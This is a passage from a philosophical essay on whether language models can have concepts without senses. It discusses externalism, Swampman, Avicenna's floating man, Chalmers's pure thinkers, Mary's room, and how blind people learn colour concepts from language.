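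Later that year, *mini-vec2vec* (2025) approached the task with linear transformations, which are much simpler than vec2vec's neural networks. Jha and colleagues had limited their hypothesis to models with the same kind of input and training goal. But in 2025 Dominik Schnaus and colleagues matched the embeddings of pictures with those of words, again without paired examples. They succeeded for many small sets of categories, and had developed a way to find sets likely to work. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) also concerns matching across different kinds of input.

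These experiments show that the spaces are lopsided enough to be matched by their structure, as with the unequal hues, but not that either space is about the world. If two models were trained on different halves of a large library of stories about the same invented kingdom, their embeddings might match just as well, yet their symbols for its rivers would not refer to any rivers. Matching a space to pictures isn't enough either, though it seems more promising. Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The trail doesn't depict Churchill, because the ant has never seen him and the likeness is an accident.

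People wrote about coconuts after seeing them, or after hearing about them from others who had. So, unlike the ant's trail, the text does not match its subject by accident.

### Water on Twin Earth

In his most influential argument, from 1975, Putnam imagines a planet called Twin Earth. It is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ. An Englishwoman in 1750 and her counterpart on Twin Earth both call the liquid they drink "water". Neither knows any chemistry, and they have the same beliefs about the liquid. But the Englishwoman's word refers to H2O and her counterpart's refers to XYZ. If someone secretly gave the Englishwoman a glass of XYZ and she called it water, she would be mistaken. Since the two women are alike on the inside, the difference in what their words refer to must come from their surroundings.

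Externalism is the view that what a thought is about depends partly on things outside the thinker. Putnam added that what a person's words refer to can depend on other people. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still say something false by pointing at an elm and calling it a beech. Her word "beech" refers to beeches because she uses it to mean the kind of tree that experts call a beech.

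Tyler Burge extended the argument to thoughts in 1979. A man with arthritis in his wrists tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the man accepts the correction. He had a false belief about arthritis, so he had the concept ARTHRITIS even though he partly misunderstood it. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same inner history, in a community where doctors also use "arthritis" for some pains in the thigh. There his belief is true, and he has a different concept.

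It is hard to construct a case like this for TWO. People on Twin Earth would have to count and calculate with "two" exactly as we do but refer to something else. The liquids called "water" on the two planets can differ in a way nobody has noticed, but two doesn't seem to have any hidden feature that could differ while all the counting and adding stayed the same.

Deference can affect mathematical concepts, though. Suppose a student thinks that 1 is a prime number and is willing to accept correction. She is wrong today, but in the eighteenth century, when many mathematicians counted 1 as prime, she could have been right, because her word "prime" would have expressed a different concept. Chalmers accepts that even TWO can depend on a community in this way if the thinker defers to others. He denies that it must, because the arguments of Putnam and Burge don't apply to a thinker who works out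 that two and two make four and defers to nobody. He finds it very plausible that *some* thought depends on the environment, which he calls weak externalism, but much less plausible that *all* thought does, which he calls strong externalism.

A strong externalist could appeal to an argument that Saul Kripke published in 1982. Any thinker has done only finitely many sums, and those sums fit both addition and some other rule that gives different answers for numbers she has never considered. Kripke asked what makes it true that she means addition. Some philosophers answer that other people's readiness to correct her does. If they are right, it is hard to see how a solitary thinker could mean addition. But the community has also done only finitely many sums, so it is unclear whether its corrections can settle what anyone means.

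### Two newcomers without a past

If strong externalism is true, a being with no past has no concepts, not even TWO. In his 1966 article, Unger used an example of such a being to argue instead that experience is not strictly necessary for understanding. Suppose a woman learned TWO from blocks, and a duplicate of her has just been created. The blocks can affect the woman's reasoning today only through the traces they left in her. The duplicate has the same traces, although no past experience produced them. So it seems that the duplicate can understand whatever the woman can.

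In 1987 Donald Davidson described a similar being and drew almost the opposite conclusion. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. The lightning destroys him and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" leaves the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy. Davidson denied that Swampman recognises the friends, since it has never met them. He also denied that Swampman means anything by the word "house", since it did not learn the word in a setting that could have given it a meaning. He didn't see how Swampman could have any thoughts.

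Davidson compared thoughts with sunburn. Two patches of skin may be exactly alike, but only the one that the sun burned is sunburnt. The comparison works well for thoughts about Davidson's friends. If Swampman and another copy appeared on two planets with different inhabitants, nothing inside them could make their thoughts be about different people. It works less well for arithmetic. If Swampman divides a restaurant bill by three and gets the right answer, Davidson has to say that Swampman was not thinking about numbers or anything else. One could instead say, consistent with weak externalism, that Swampman has TWO and AND but does not yet have WATER or any concept of a particular friend.

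Ruth Millikan largely agrees with Davidson. She explains what mental states represent by what they are for, and on her view this depends on a history of selection. An accidental copy of a heart has no such history, so it does not have the function of pumping blood, and an accidental copy of a belief represents nothing for the same reason. Davidson later said that Swampman embarrassed him, because he thought stories about things that never happen are a poor way to test our concepts. The same doubt applies to Unger's duplicate.

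Even if Davidson's verdict is right, it does little to support the view that concepts require senses. Swampman can see and hear from the moment he appears, so if he has no thoughts, it is because he lacks a history. A system without senses could still have a history, and a text-trained system has one that leads back, through its text, to the things people wrote about.

### Borrowed names

Could that history be enough? Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two ways someone might come across the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants wandering through sand happen to form the pattern. In the other, a student called Luke sends it as a text message. Luke has said something false about Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this, but the ants have not said anything.

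Luke's knowledge of Peano can't explain the difference, because he has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was wrong. His only substantial belief about Peano is really true of Gödel. Following Kripke and Putnam, Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Luke's word refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. If that is what matters, then whether a language model's words refer depends on whether it belongs to the community too, not on whether it has met Peano or touched an apple. Chalmers similarly concludes that two text-only thinkers who were exact duplicates, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, could use "water" for H2O and XYZ respectively, although neither had come into contact with either liquid.

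Belonging to the community may require making some of the inferences that other members make, for example from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". Mandelkern and Linzen think this requirement is unlikely to be the obstacle, because language models are good at connecting words. Intentions are more of a problem. In a passage that *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) quotes, Kripke says that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. In Kripke's example, someone who names his aardvark "Napoleon" doesn't have this intention, so he isn't referring to the emperor when he uses the name.

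Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can't require much reflection, since small children use names successfully without thinking about reference or communities. They leave open whether language models have even this undemanding intention. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) is more doubtful. It warns against making it trivial to belong to a linguistic community, and suggests that inheriting a causal link to human language might not be enough for reference.

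Even if the argument about Peano succeeds, it leaves open whether a language model has concepts, because words can refer when the thing that produced them has no concepts. The copies of "Peano" that a printing press produces refer to Peano, but nobody thinks the press has the concept PEANO. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's *words* refer, and set aside whether the model itself refers to anything. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, whom they cite, argue in a 2024 paper that language models are not members of our communities but that their words still refer, because the models are causally sensitive to whether their data are intelligible.

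Mandelkern and Linzen's last example comes closer to that question. Izzy has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and eventually sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would say Izzy can write about Peano, and probably that he can think about him. But Izzy is human, and we readily assume he has intentions and wants to get out. Anyone who doubts that a language model has intentions and desires will not think the two cases are alike.

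In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) reject this way of arguing. They think we should start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France, and they deny that there is a symbol grounding problem. They are right that a theory of reference shouldn't overrule every observation that conflicts with it. But the octopus case was designed to cast doubt on this kind of observation, so repeating the observation won't persuade Bender and Koller.

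### What training could add

Coelho Mollo and Millière try to explain what would make a model's internal states, and not only its words, be about things. They separate five meanings of "grounding" that people often confuse. A representation of dogs may be connected to dogs themselves, to sensory representations of dogs, to other words, to what two speakers have agreed they are discussing, or to facts in a database. Only the connection to dogs themselves, which they call referential grounding, answers Harnad's original question.

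In a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, though the causal chain may be long and indirect. Evolution, learning or training must also have kept the state because carrying that information helped the system. This second condition explains how a state can be mistaken. For example, a frog's brain state may have the function of indicating flies, and it misrepresents when a passing pellet triggers it.

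They argue that text can satisfy the condition about information because people who live in the world produced it, and that people also depend on long causal chains when they learn about quarks or ancient cities. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly proposes that when people use words to refer to things, they leave traces in the relations among the words, and that training may turn these traces into stable numerical relations inside a model. Combining structure with history in this way helps answer Newman's objection, because the numerical relations may match many things, but only some of those things helped produce them.

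The condition about history is harder to satisfy. A model trained only to predict text is rewarded for the right next word, whether or not what it writes is true. But companies train chatbots further to give accurate answers. Suppose an internal state helps a model answer correctly that uranium is denser than lead. If training strengthens that state because the answer is correct, uranium's density helps explain why the model has the state. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim, more tentatively, that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Researchers have trained models only to predict legal moves in a board game and found internal states that encode the board position and affect the models' moves.

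On this account, a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a concept to be about something. A model that receives images might represent only patterns of pixels if its training favoured nothing more. But Coelho Mollo and Millière single out recent models that learn from images, language and a robot's movements together, because training preserves some of their internal states for helping the robot act successfully.

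One reader, Wojciech Kryszak, commented that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until they guide behaviour successfully, and asked what the difference was. If a thermostat meets the conditions, they may seem too easy to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept some of this, because they do not claim that a system with referring states has a mind or understands anything. For the same reason, their account does not show that a language model has concepts. A state that carries information about uranium would meet Evans's generality constraint only if it were available for many different thoughts.

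It is also hard to find out whether a given model meets the condition about history. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, propose tests that distinguish what a mechanism does now from why training kept it. They tried the tests on a simple agent that moves around a grid and, in a pilot, on word embeddings. In both cases they found evidence that a particular mechanism contributes to present success, which one can test by switching it off, but they could not establish that training had kept the mechanism for that reason. The grid agent also interpreted each of its six basic symbols accurately but failed on a combination that was not in its training, although combining its own interpretations by the proper rule would have given the right answer.

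Even if a model's internal state refers to something, it may not refer to what we expect. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model might track features that help with prediction but don't correspond to any human concept. Its state for "coconut" could then be about something in the world other than coconuts.

Harnad would say that none of this replaces acting on things and finding out whether one was right. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, agree with him that a system must act, but not that it needs a body. They imagine a language model that browses the internet, writes and edits files, makes its own tools and sees the results. Such a system could learn the concept FILE by trial and error, for example by deleting a file and then seeing that it is gone. It would then have some directly grounded words without eyes or hands. But Harnad's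 starting set comes from the words that children learn earliest, and few of those refer to things in a file system.

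## Thinkers without senses and worlds without particulars

A program that learns the concept FILE by deleting files still gets information from outside itself. Philosophers have also imagined thinkers that get none. If even one such thinker is possible, and what it does is thinking, then the abstraction premise and the unrestricted sense-thought thesis are both false.

### The floating man

Around 1027 Avicenna asked his readers to imagine coming into existence all at once, fully grown, in mid-air or in a void. Something covers your eyes, you feel no air against your skin, and your limbs are spread so that they don't touch. Avicenna thinks you would affirm that you exist, but not that you have limbs, a heart or a brain, or any length, width or depth.

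Aristotle had defined the soul by its relation to a body, and Avicenna wanted to show that this relation is not essential to the soul. Adamson and Benevich (2018), in *The Thought Experimental Method*, explain that he was applying a general test, by which a feature is essential to a thing if and only if nobody can grasp the thing without grasping the feature. You can understand what a triangle is without thinking of three equal sides, so equal sides are not essential to triangles. In the same way, the floating man grasps his soul without grasping any body.

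Critics often accuse Avicenna of a fallacy. Adamson (2025), in *Avicennan and Cartesian Doubt*, illustrates it with Peter Parker: someone can be aware of Peter Parker without being aware of Spider-Man, even though they are the same person. Almotahari, in *Conscious Thought Under Sensory Deprivation*, thinks Avicenna can avoid the fallacy. If you know Lady Gaga, you know Stefani Germanotta, even if you have never heard that name. So if the floating man knows himself and does not know his body, he and his body are two things. We can leave this dispute open here, because a man who was identical with his body might still think without sensing anything.

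The relevant question is whether the floating man would think at all. Michael Marmura complained that Avicenna assumes the man would be aware of himself. Adamson and Benevich answer that this is a premise of the argument, not its conclusion, and that Avicenna expected a perceptive reader to find it obvious. That is a fair defence of Avicenna. But Marmura's complaint has some force against anyone who uses the case to show that thinking does not require sensing, because they are trying to prove what Avicenna took for granted. The medieval philosopher Matthew of Aquasparta used it this way for self-consciousness.

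The floating man also has senses, even if he isn't using them. Chalmers points out that the man could see if someone uncovered his eyes, and may be able to feel his posture or form mental images. At most, then, the case shows that someone can think without using his senses. One could try to strengthen it by arguing that thought can't depend on a capacity the thinker isn't using. Barsalou would disagree, because on his theory the man thinks with the visual areas of his brain, which are still there when his eyes are covered.

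Drawing on Evans, Almotahari raises a different doubt. To think "I think", and not just "it thinks" in the way we say "it is raining", the man must distinguish himself from everything else. Perhaps people do this by representing a space they could move through, with an up and a down. If representing such a space requires senses and movement, the man cannot think about himself, and Avicenna has described something impossible. But there may be other ways to draw the distinction, since a thinker that decides which sum to do next can tell what it decided from what merely occurred to it. Arithmetic is also a safer example of thought without senses than self-awareness is, because nobody needs the concept "I" to think that two and two make four.

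### Angels and souls after death

Aquinas's angels have no bodies, so they have no sense organs and no phantasms to abstract from. In the *Summa* he says that God gives them their intelligible species when he creates them. According to *Of The Mode Of Angelic Knowledge*, an angel can use one of these innate species to know at once everything that falls under it.

Aquinas considers an objection to this. A likeness in the mind must either cause the thing it resembles, as an architect's idea causes a house, or be caused by it, as a portrait is by its sitter. Angels did not make the world, so it seems they must get their concepts from it. Aquinas replies that the likeness and the thing can have a common cause. God makes horses according to his own idea of them and gives angels a likeness of the same idea. Similarly, a brochure printed from an architect's plans can match houses the printer has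 never seen.

*Of The Angel's Knowledge Of Immaterial Things* also considers the objection that if God now created a new angel, the existing angels would have no innate species by which to know it. Aquinas answers that God would give them the extra species. So angels depend on their maker to foresee which concepts they will need, or to supply more later.

It isn't clear that angels have concepts in the sense of parts that recur in different thoughts. Aquinas says that an angel sees in one act what a horse is and everything that belongs to it, whereas we join a predicate to a subject, as when we think that horses are animals. If an angel's knowledge isn't put together from parts, Evans's generality constraint doesn't obviously apply to it.

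Human souls after death are a harder case for Aquinas, because he thinks that people in this life cannot understand anything without turning to phantasms. Death destroys the senses and the imagination, so a soul without its body should apparently understand nothing. In *The knowledge of the separated soul*, he mentions an easy solution, which he attributes to the Platonists. If the body only hinders understanding, the soul will understand better without it. Aquinas rejects this because having a body would then be bad for the soul.

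Aquinas's own answer is that how a thing acts depends on how it exists. A soul in a body turns to phantasms, and a soul without one receives species from God, as angels do. But these species are too general for the human intellect, the weakest kind, to use well. Aquinas compares it to people who can't follow a general principle until someone takes them through it case by case. A separated soul therefore has only "general and confused" knowledge of most natural things. It keeps what its intellect learned in life, and it knows some individuals, such as those it already knew or cared about.

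He adds that souls cannot rely only on what they kept, because a young child's soul would then have no means of understanding. So on his account, a child who died before abstracting any concepts could still think. She would be a human counterexample to the abstraction premise, but not to the past-directed sense-thought thesis, because she could once sense.

Aquinas's account of angels and separated souls shows that he thought people need images because they have bodies, not because concepts themselves require them. The account will not persuade someone who does not believe in such beings.

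### The case for pure thinkers

Chalmers looks for an example that does not depend on theology or on a thinker with unused senses. His pure thinkers, which have never had senses or imagery, could be artificial systems with no inputs or outputs. He mentions Robert Sawyer's novel *Wake*, in which a system rather like this gradually wakes up and starts to think.

Suppose the system thinks only about arithmetic. It might prove that there are infinitely many primes. If we multiply together the primes on any finite list and add one, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so the result must have a prime factor that isn't on the list. For example, 2 × 3 × 5 + 1 = 31, which is itself prime. Following this proof doesn't seem to require the look or sound of anything, though people often write it down.

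Chalmers's argument that pure thinkers are possible goes like this:

1. We can conceive of a pure thinker, at least on first appearances.
2. If we can conceive of something on first appearances, it is possible unless there is a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt either that we have really conceived of it or that it is possible.
3. There is no convincing defeater.
4. So pure thinkers are possible, and the unrestricted sense-thought thesis is false.

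The most important kind of defeater would be a hidden nature of thinking. Someone in 1750 could apparently conceive of water that contained no hydrogen, but water turned out to be H2O, so such water is impossible. Scientists might similarly discover that thinking involves the senses. In that case, a machine without senses could at best do something that resembles thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He doubts that the concept of thinking works like the concept of water, since we would say that Martians think even if they did it very differently from us. He also argues that schminking would be just as significant as thinking.

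Chalmers considers five theories that might tie thought to the senses in this way. Each has a weak version about some thought and a strong version about all thought, and only the strong version would rule out pure thinkers.

- **Strong concept empiricism** puts something sensory in every concept. Chalmers replies that this is doubtful even for people's mathematical concepts, and that a machine's concepts could differ from ours.
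- **Strong externalism** makes all thought depend partly on the thinker's environment. Chalmers's answer is again the thinker who adds two and two and defers to nobody.
- **The strong extended mind thesis** says that all thinking consists partly of active connections to tools outside the thinker. In 1998 Chalmers and Andy Clark argued for the weak version, using a man who keeps addresses in a notebook because his memory is failing. They compared his notebook with another person's unaided memory, so their argument assumes that some thinking happens without tools.
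- **The strong embodied mind thesis** says that all thinking consists partly of processes that involve the body. Chalmers cites recent reviews that find the weak version much more plausible.
- **The strong enactive mind thesis** says the same about movement. He allows that arithmetic may require mental action, but finds it much less plausible that it requires being able to move a body.

He calls these replies quick and far from conclusive, and accepts that someone might still discover a hidden nature of thought that connects at least human thinking to the senses.

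### From conceivable to possible

Premise 2 is open to doubt. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, mathematicians could imagine someone finding positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* for which *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ, with *n* a whole number greater than 2. For a long time nobody could see anything wrong with this idea, but no such numbers could exist. Chalmers can rightly say that Wiles's proof is a defeater, but nobody had it in 1900, when such numbers were just as impossible. Failing to find a defeater is therefore evidence only to the extent that we would have found one if it existed. The argument gives us a presumption in favour of pure thinkers, and those who disagree have to explain what thinking about primes needs from the senses.

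Chalmers may also be assuming what he wants to prove. We can imagine a machine with no inputs that goes through the steps of the proof. But to imagine a pure *thinker*, we have to add that the machine is judging that there are infinitely many primes. Those who believe that thought requires senses can accept that such a machine is possible and deny that it makes this judgment. MINIMO exists and proves theorems, and that hasn't settled whether it thinks, so it is hard to see how imagining a similar machine could settle the question.

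It may be better to start with someone who clearly thinks and change her gradually. She could be a mathematician with aphantasia, who works on primes without picturing anything. Suppose she loses all her senses and a newly created duplicate then replaces her, as in Unger's example. The work on primes does not obviously stop being thought at any stage, and the duplicate is close to being a pure thinker.

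There are two good replies. First, the mathematician's brain still has areas that developed for seeing, and she may use them without being aware of it, so the duplicate may not lack everything sensory. Second, being able to do without any one of several things doesn't mean being able to do without all of them, just as an aeroplane with four engines can keep flying if any one fails but not if they all do. Given these replies, the sense-thought thesis could still be true, but someone who relies on them must still explain what the duplicate's visual areas contribute to a proof about primes.

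Uriah Kriegel imagined a similar case in 2015. Zoe is a mathematical genius with no sensory experience, pleasure, pain or emotion, although she had sensory experiences in the past and her brain still processes information from her senses. Kriegel used her to argue that thinking has an experience of its own. Chalmers is sympathetic to this view and imagines pure thinkers as conscious, but his argument does not require them to be. If all experience were sensory, a pure thinker could still think without being conscious.

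### What a pure thinker could think

If pure thinkers are possible, they could think about more than arithmetic. Chalmers thinks a pure thinker could have logical concepts such as AND and EXISTS, and the concepts I, THINK and JUDGE, so it could think "I think, therefore I am". He thinks it could also have the concepts OBJECT, PROPERTY, PART, CAUSE, LAW, CHANCE, TRUTH and REFERENCE, because it is hard to find any essential role for the senses in having these concepts, or to construct a Twin Earth case for them.

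This reason is more convincing for AND, whose rules of inference we can write down, than for CAUSE. People may get much of their understanding of causes from pushing things and watching what happens. But a pure thinker's thoughts would cause one another, so it would be in contact with some causes.

With these concepts it could form hypotheses about the world outside it, such as that there is another thinker, that something causes its thoughts, or that there are three quantities that obey a certain law. If it can introspect, it might also find evidence. For example, it might notice an error in every hundredth step of its reasoning, suspect an outside cause that recurs in the same pattern, and test this by predicting the next error. Chalmers suggests that a pure thinker could develop a small empirical science of its own thinking in this way. Without introspection, it could still speculate about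 the world but would have very little evidence.

He expects pure thinkers to be largely "structuralist thinkers", at least about things other than minds. They would describe the world by how its parts are related, as some philosophers believe physics does. Newman's objection threatens such descriptions if they leave the relations completely unspecified, so it matters a lot whether a pure thinker has the concepts CAUSE and LAW.

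A pure thinker could not use THIS or THAT for something it perceives, because it perceives nothing. If it can introspect, it could use them for its own thoughts. It also could not think of Barack Obama or water in the ordinary way, because nothing connects it to either. It could only use a description that happens to fit, if it had the concepts to construct one.

Space is a disputed case. Chalmers is inclined to think that part of our concept of space comes from perceiving it. A pure thinker could still learn geometry as mathematics, by treating each point as three numbers and calculating distances from them. But three numbers can also stand for the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour. Someone who knew only the mathematics might not know whether she was thinking about places or colours.

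He seems to have been unsure whether a pure thinker could have concepts of time. In *Can Large Language Models Think?* (2023), the slides for his address, he listed NOW and BEFORE among the concepts it could plausibly have. In the published version he calls the question difficult, though he says a pure thinker might get a concept of time by noticing how its thoughts follow one another. Kant would object that noticing this order already depends on perceiving things outside us.

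### Mary and the colour red

Chalmers thinks a pure thinker could have concepts such as RED, PAINFUL and LOUD only partially, and he explains this by comparing the thinker with Mary, a scientist whom the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined in 1982. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she learns every physical fact about colour and colour vision from books and a black-and-white television. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Jackson concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts, though he later changed his mind.

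In her room, Mary knew that ripe tomatoes are red and that orange lies between red and yellow. Chalmers says her understanding of the concept RED was incomplete and depended on what other people told her and perhaps on her knowledge of how the colours are related. On his view, she doesn't fully have the concept until she sees the colour.

Ball argued in 2009 that people like Mary have the concept all along. In her room, Mary can wonder what it is like to see red. When she leaves, she finds the answer to that question, so the question and the answer seem to use the same concept. Chalmers can reply that she gains a second concept of red and discovers that it refers to the same colour as the first. On either view, Mary could think about red before she had seen it, but the views differ on whether she needed a further concept to think about it as sighted people do.

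The comparison with Mary understates a pure thinker's difficulty, because Mary has senses. She has seen black, white and grey, so she knows what it is for something to look a certain way, and she has teachers to correct her. A pure thinker has neither. It might deduce that there could be a family of qualities related to one another as colours are, but it would have no way of knowing that some of them are colours.

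Concepts of bodily action raise a similar difficulty. Chalmers thinks a pure thinker couldn't fully have WALKING or DANCING, and it certainly couldn't know how to ride a bicycle. But it would perform mental actions, so it could have the concept DECIDING, and it might understand walking as a pattern of changes that some systems produce.

### Adding words

Chalmers also imagines a "pure thinker/talker", which is like a pure thinker except that it can understand and produce language. It receives words in some discrete form, as a language model does, or perhaps by telepathy, rather than by hearing speech or seeing print. If this channel counts as a sense, it is the only one the thinker/talker has.

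Harnad's learner cannot learn what the words mean from a Chinese dictionary alone. But if Chalmers is right about pure thinkers, a thinker/talker starts with the concepts AND, THREE, CAUSE and THINK, and can look for words whose use fits them. Harnad would deny that it starts with these concepts, but the dictionary example alone does not show that it lacks them.

Once a system without senses understands some words, it can learn about particular things. Chalmers's slides mention a large collection of questions and answers about the New York subway, including one that says City Hall is three stops downtown from 8th Street. From enough of these, the system could work out which stations are next to each other and where the lines meet. It would then have a correct map of the New York subway, even without fully understanding what a station or a train is.

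Other people's words also connect a thinker/talker with individuals, as they connected Luke with Peano. After reading that Obama was president and comes from Hawaii, it can think about Obama himself. It can even borrow a speaker's use of THAT, so if someone looks across a room and says "That person is hungry", the thinker/talker can think about the same person. If someone tells it "I am conscious", it knows at least that it has received those words. It may also know that someone else is conscious, depending on when being told something is enough to know it.

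A thinker/talker still has only a partial grasp of RED, but it is now closer to Mary's position because it can defer to people who see. Chalmers argues only that if language models can't think, it isn't because they lack other senses. He does not claim that they are thinker/talkers.

### A world of sounds

Chalmers's thinkers lack senses, but they may live in a world full of particulars. According to the abstraction premise, a thinker needs both senses and particulars to sense. We can see whether it needs the particulars by imagining a thinker that senses but does not identify any individual things. Chalmers compares his question about pure thinkers with P. F. Strawson's question in *Individuals* (1959) about what someone with only auditory experience could think.

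Strawson supposed that sounds alone give no idea of place, and that we hear a sound as coming from the left only because we also see, touch and move. His imagined hearer, which has no other senses, notices pitch, loudness and the order of sounds. If it hears a tune, then silence, then the same tune, we can ask whether it heard one performance that it stopped hearing for a while, or two. The hearer has no use for this distinction, because it has no idea of anywhere the first performance could have continued while it wasn't listening. So it can recognise a kind of sound, but not a particular sound it has heard before.

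Strawson then added a master-sound, a tone that the hearer always hears and that gradually changes in pitch. When the tone is low, the hearer also hears a certain tune. As the tone rises, the tune fades and another replaces it. When the tone sinks again, the first tune returns at the point it would have reached if it had never stopped. The hearer now has some reason to think that the tune continued unheard, and the pitch of the tone serves as the tune's place.

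Evans objected in 1980 that the master-sound might give the hearer only a pattern in its own experiences, and no idea of what an unheard sound would be. If he is right, even the master-sound doesn't give the hearer a concept of particular things that exist when nobody perceives them. But he did not deny that the hearer could recognise kinds of sound.

Strawson's view reverses the order in Locke's account, in which children start with ideas of particular people. A baby may respond to her nurse's face without any idea that today's nurse is the same person as yesterday's. For Strawson, thinking of the nurse as one person who comes and goes takes more than recognising what nurses look like, so general thought may come first. An abstractionist can correctly reply that each hearing of a tune is a particular event, whatever the hearer thinks about it. But then abstraction doesn't require the thinker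 to have any idea of particulars.

### Talking without naming things

Strawson also described sentences that mention no individual things, which he called feature-placing. When we say "It is raining" or "There is gold here", we say that a general feature is present at some place or time. Rain and gold fit this form easily, but Strawson considered whether people could talk about cats in the same way. A speaker might say "cat here", and later "more cat" or "cat again". She would begin to talk about particular cats only when she distinguished between the same cat coming back and a different cat appearing.

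Her world could still be full of particular cats, but she has no way to say that two sightings were of the same cat. "Here" and "now" also pick out particular places and times, so even this language may not avoid particulars entirely.

A pure thinker could place features only among its own thoughts, perhaps by thinking "doubt now" and then "certainty now". The eighteenth-century German writer Georg Christoph Lichtenberg suggested that we say "it thinks" the way we say "it is lightning". A thinker that followed his advice would have the general concept DOUBT but would not think of anyone as doing the doubting. It could therefore avoid Almotahari's doubt about the floating man, which concerns only the concept I.

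A world without particulars is much harder to imagine than a language that doesn't mention them. Thinkers and their individual acts of thinking are particulars, so such a world would have nobody in it to have a concept. If concepts are abstract objects, they might exist there, but nobody would grasp them. This has nothing to do with the senses, since a pure thinker would be missing too. But the abstraction premise raises the narrower question of whether someone could have a concept when there are no particulars of the kind it is about.

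### Universals with no instances

Plato and Aristotle disagreed about whether universals need instances. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates argues that sticks and stones that look equal always fall short of perfect equality. He reasons that we must already know what equality itself is to notice this, so we cannot have learned it from sticks and stones. For Plato, the Form of equality exists whether or not anything in the world is perfectly equal. Aristotle, by contrast, says in the *Categories* that if everything were white, there would be whiteness but no blackness.

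The philosopher David Armstrong held that every universal has an instance at some time, past, present or future. In 1977 Michael Tooley imagined a world with ten kinds of fundamental particle. Two particles can meet there in 55 combinations, 10 of the same kind and 45 of different kinds. Physicists there have studied 54 of these combinations and found a separate law for each. The remaining combination never occurs, only because of where the particles happen to be. Tooley thought there would still be a law about what would happen if they met, and that it would have to involve universals with no instances. Armstrong's followers can deny that there is any such law.

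Whoever is right about the law, the physicists can think about the fifty-fifth kind of meeting. They know both kinds of particle and what it is for particles to meet, so they can combine these concepts. Hume's missing shade of blue is a similar case with a simpler concept. Suppose that nothing has ever been that shade or ever will be. Armstrong would say there is no such universal, and Plato could say there is. But if the man can imagine the shade, he can presumably think about it whether or not the universal exists. To get from Aristotle's view to the conclusion that nobody in a white world could have the concept BLACK, we would need to add that having a concept requires a matching universal.

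Adamson and Benevich explain that, on Avicenna's view, an essence can exist in things or in a mind, and the essence of something fictional exists only in a mind. Avicenna also argued that we can understand what a triangle is without knowing whether any triangles exist. Having the concept TRIANGLE is therefore different from there being anything it applies to.

Externalists will say that some concepts are exceptions. If having the concept WATER depends on contact with water, direct or through other people, then nobody could have it in a world that had never contained water. But this applies only to WATER and concepts like it. Suppose a pure thinker wonders whether any other thinker exists, and none does. Its concept ANOTHER THINKER applies to nothing, but it still has the concept, because it understood the question.

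## What language supplies when a sense is missing

Nobody can tell a pure thinker that the sky is blue, but people born blind hear such sentences all their lives, and the training data of language models contains huge numbers of them. How much of the concept BLUE can a blind person or a language model get from words?

Locke expected a blind person to learn very little about color from language. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, recount his argument that a blind person who learns that marigolds are yellow could go on calling them yellow while believing that the word names their texture. But this mistake becomes hard to keep up as the person also hears that white shirts turn yellow with age, that smooth buses and dimpled lemons are both yellow, and that nobody can tell in the dark whether a thing is yellow.

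### How words carry traces of perception

People who can see choose their words partly by what they see. They call some shades "reddish orange" but don't call any "reddish green". They compare blushing faces to tomatoes, and sunsets to fire. A learner who has never seen a colour can notice that "red" and "orange" appear in similar contexts, and infer that red looks more like orange than like green.

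Language also helps in more ordinary ways. Some sentences state what a thing looks like, such as "flamingos are pink." Words also show how other people group things, so a learner who hears both robins and penguins called birds can expect them to have something in common. Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, describes these two sources of knowledge and a third, inference. Someone who knows that robins are birds, and that birds have wings and feathers, can work out roughly what a robin looks like without ever hearing one described.

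These sources fail on different facts, so the mistakes blind people make are evidence about which sources they use. Inference is little help with facts that seem arbitrary, since nothing about being a bird suggests being pink. Description often leaves out visible facts, because people seldom mention what everyone around them can see.

### LOOK, SEE and FLASH

In 1985, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman published a study of how blind children learn words for seeing. Much of their evidence came from a girl called Kelli. When told to touch something but not look at it, she tapped or stroked it. When told she could look, she explored it thoroughly with her hands. But she knew that other people look with their eyes, and she turned round if someone asked to see the back of her trousers. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive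 theories*, add that at the age of four Kelli knew colour was a property of physical objects that only the eyes can perceive.

Kelli could not have abstracted her concept of sighted people's looking from visual experience of her own. She seems to have combined what people said and did with her own experience of exploring things by hand. Her case shows that this is possible, but a single case can't show how common it is.

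Blind adults make finer distinctions. Kim and her colleagues mention earlier work in which both blind and sighted people treated staring as long and intense, peeking as brief, flashing as intense and intermittent, and glowing as faint and steady. Hearing may help with flashing and glowing, because they differ roughly as drumming and humming do. Colour is a harder test because, as Hauptman and colleagues point out, nothing in hearing or touch corresponds to it.

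### Hippos, flamingos and bats

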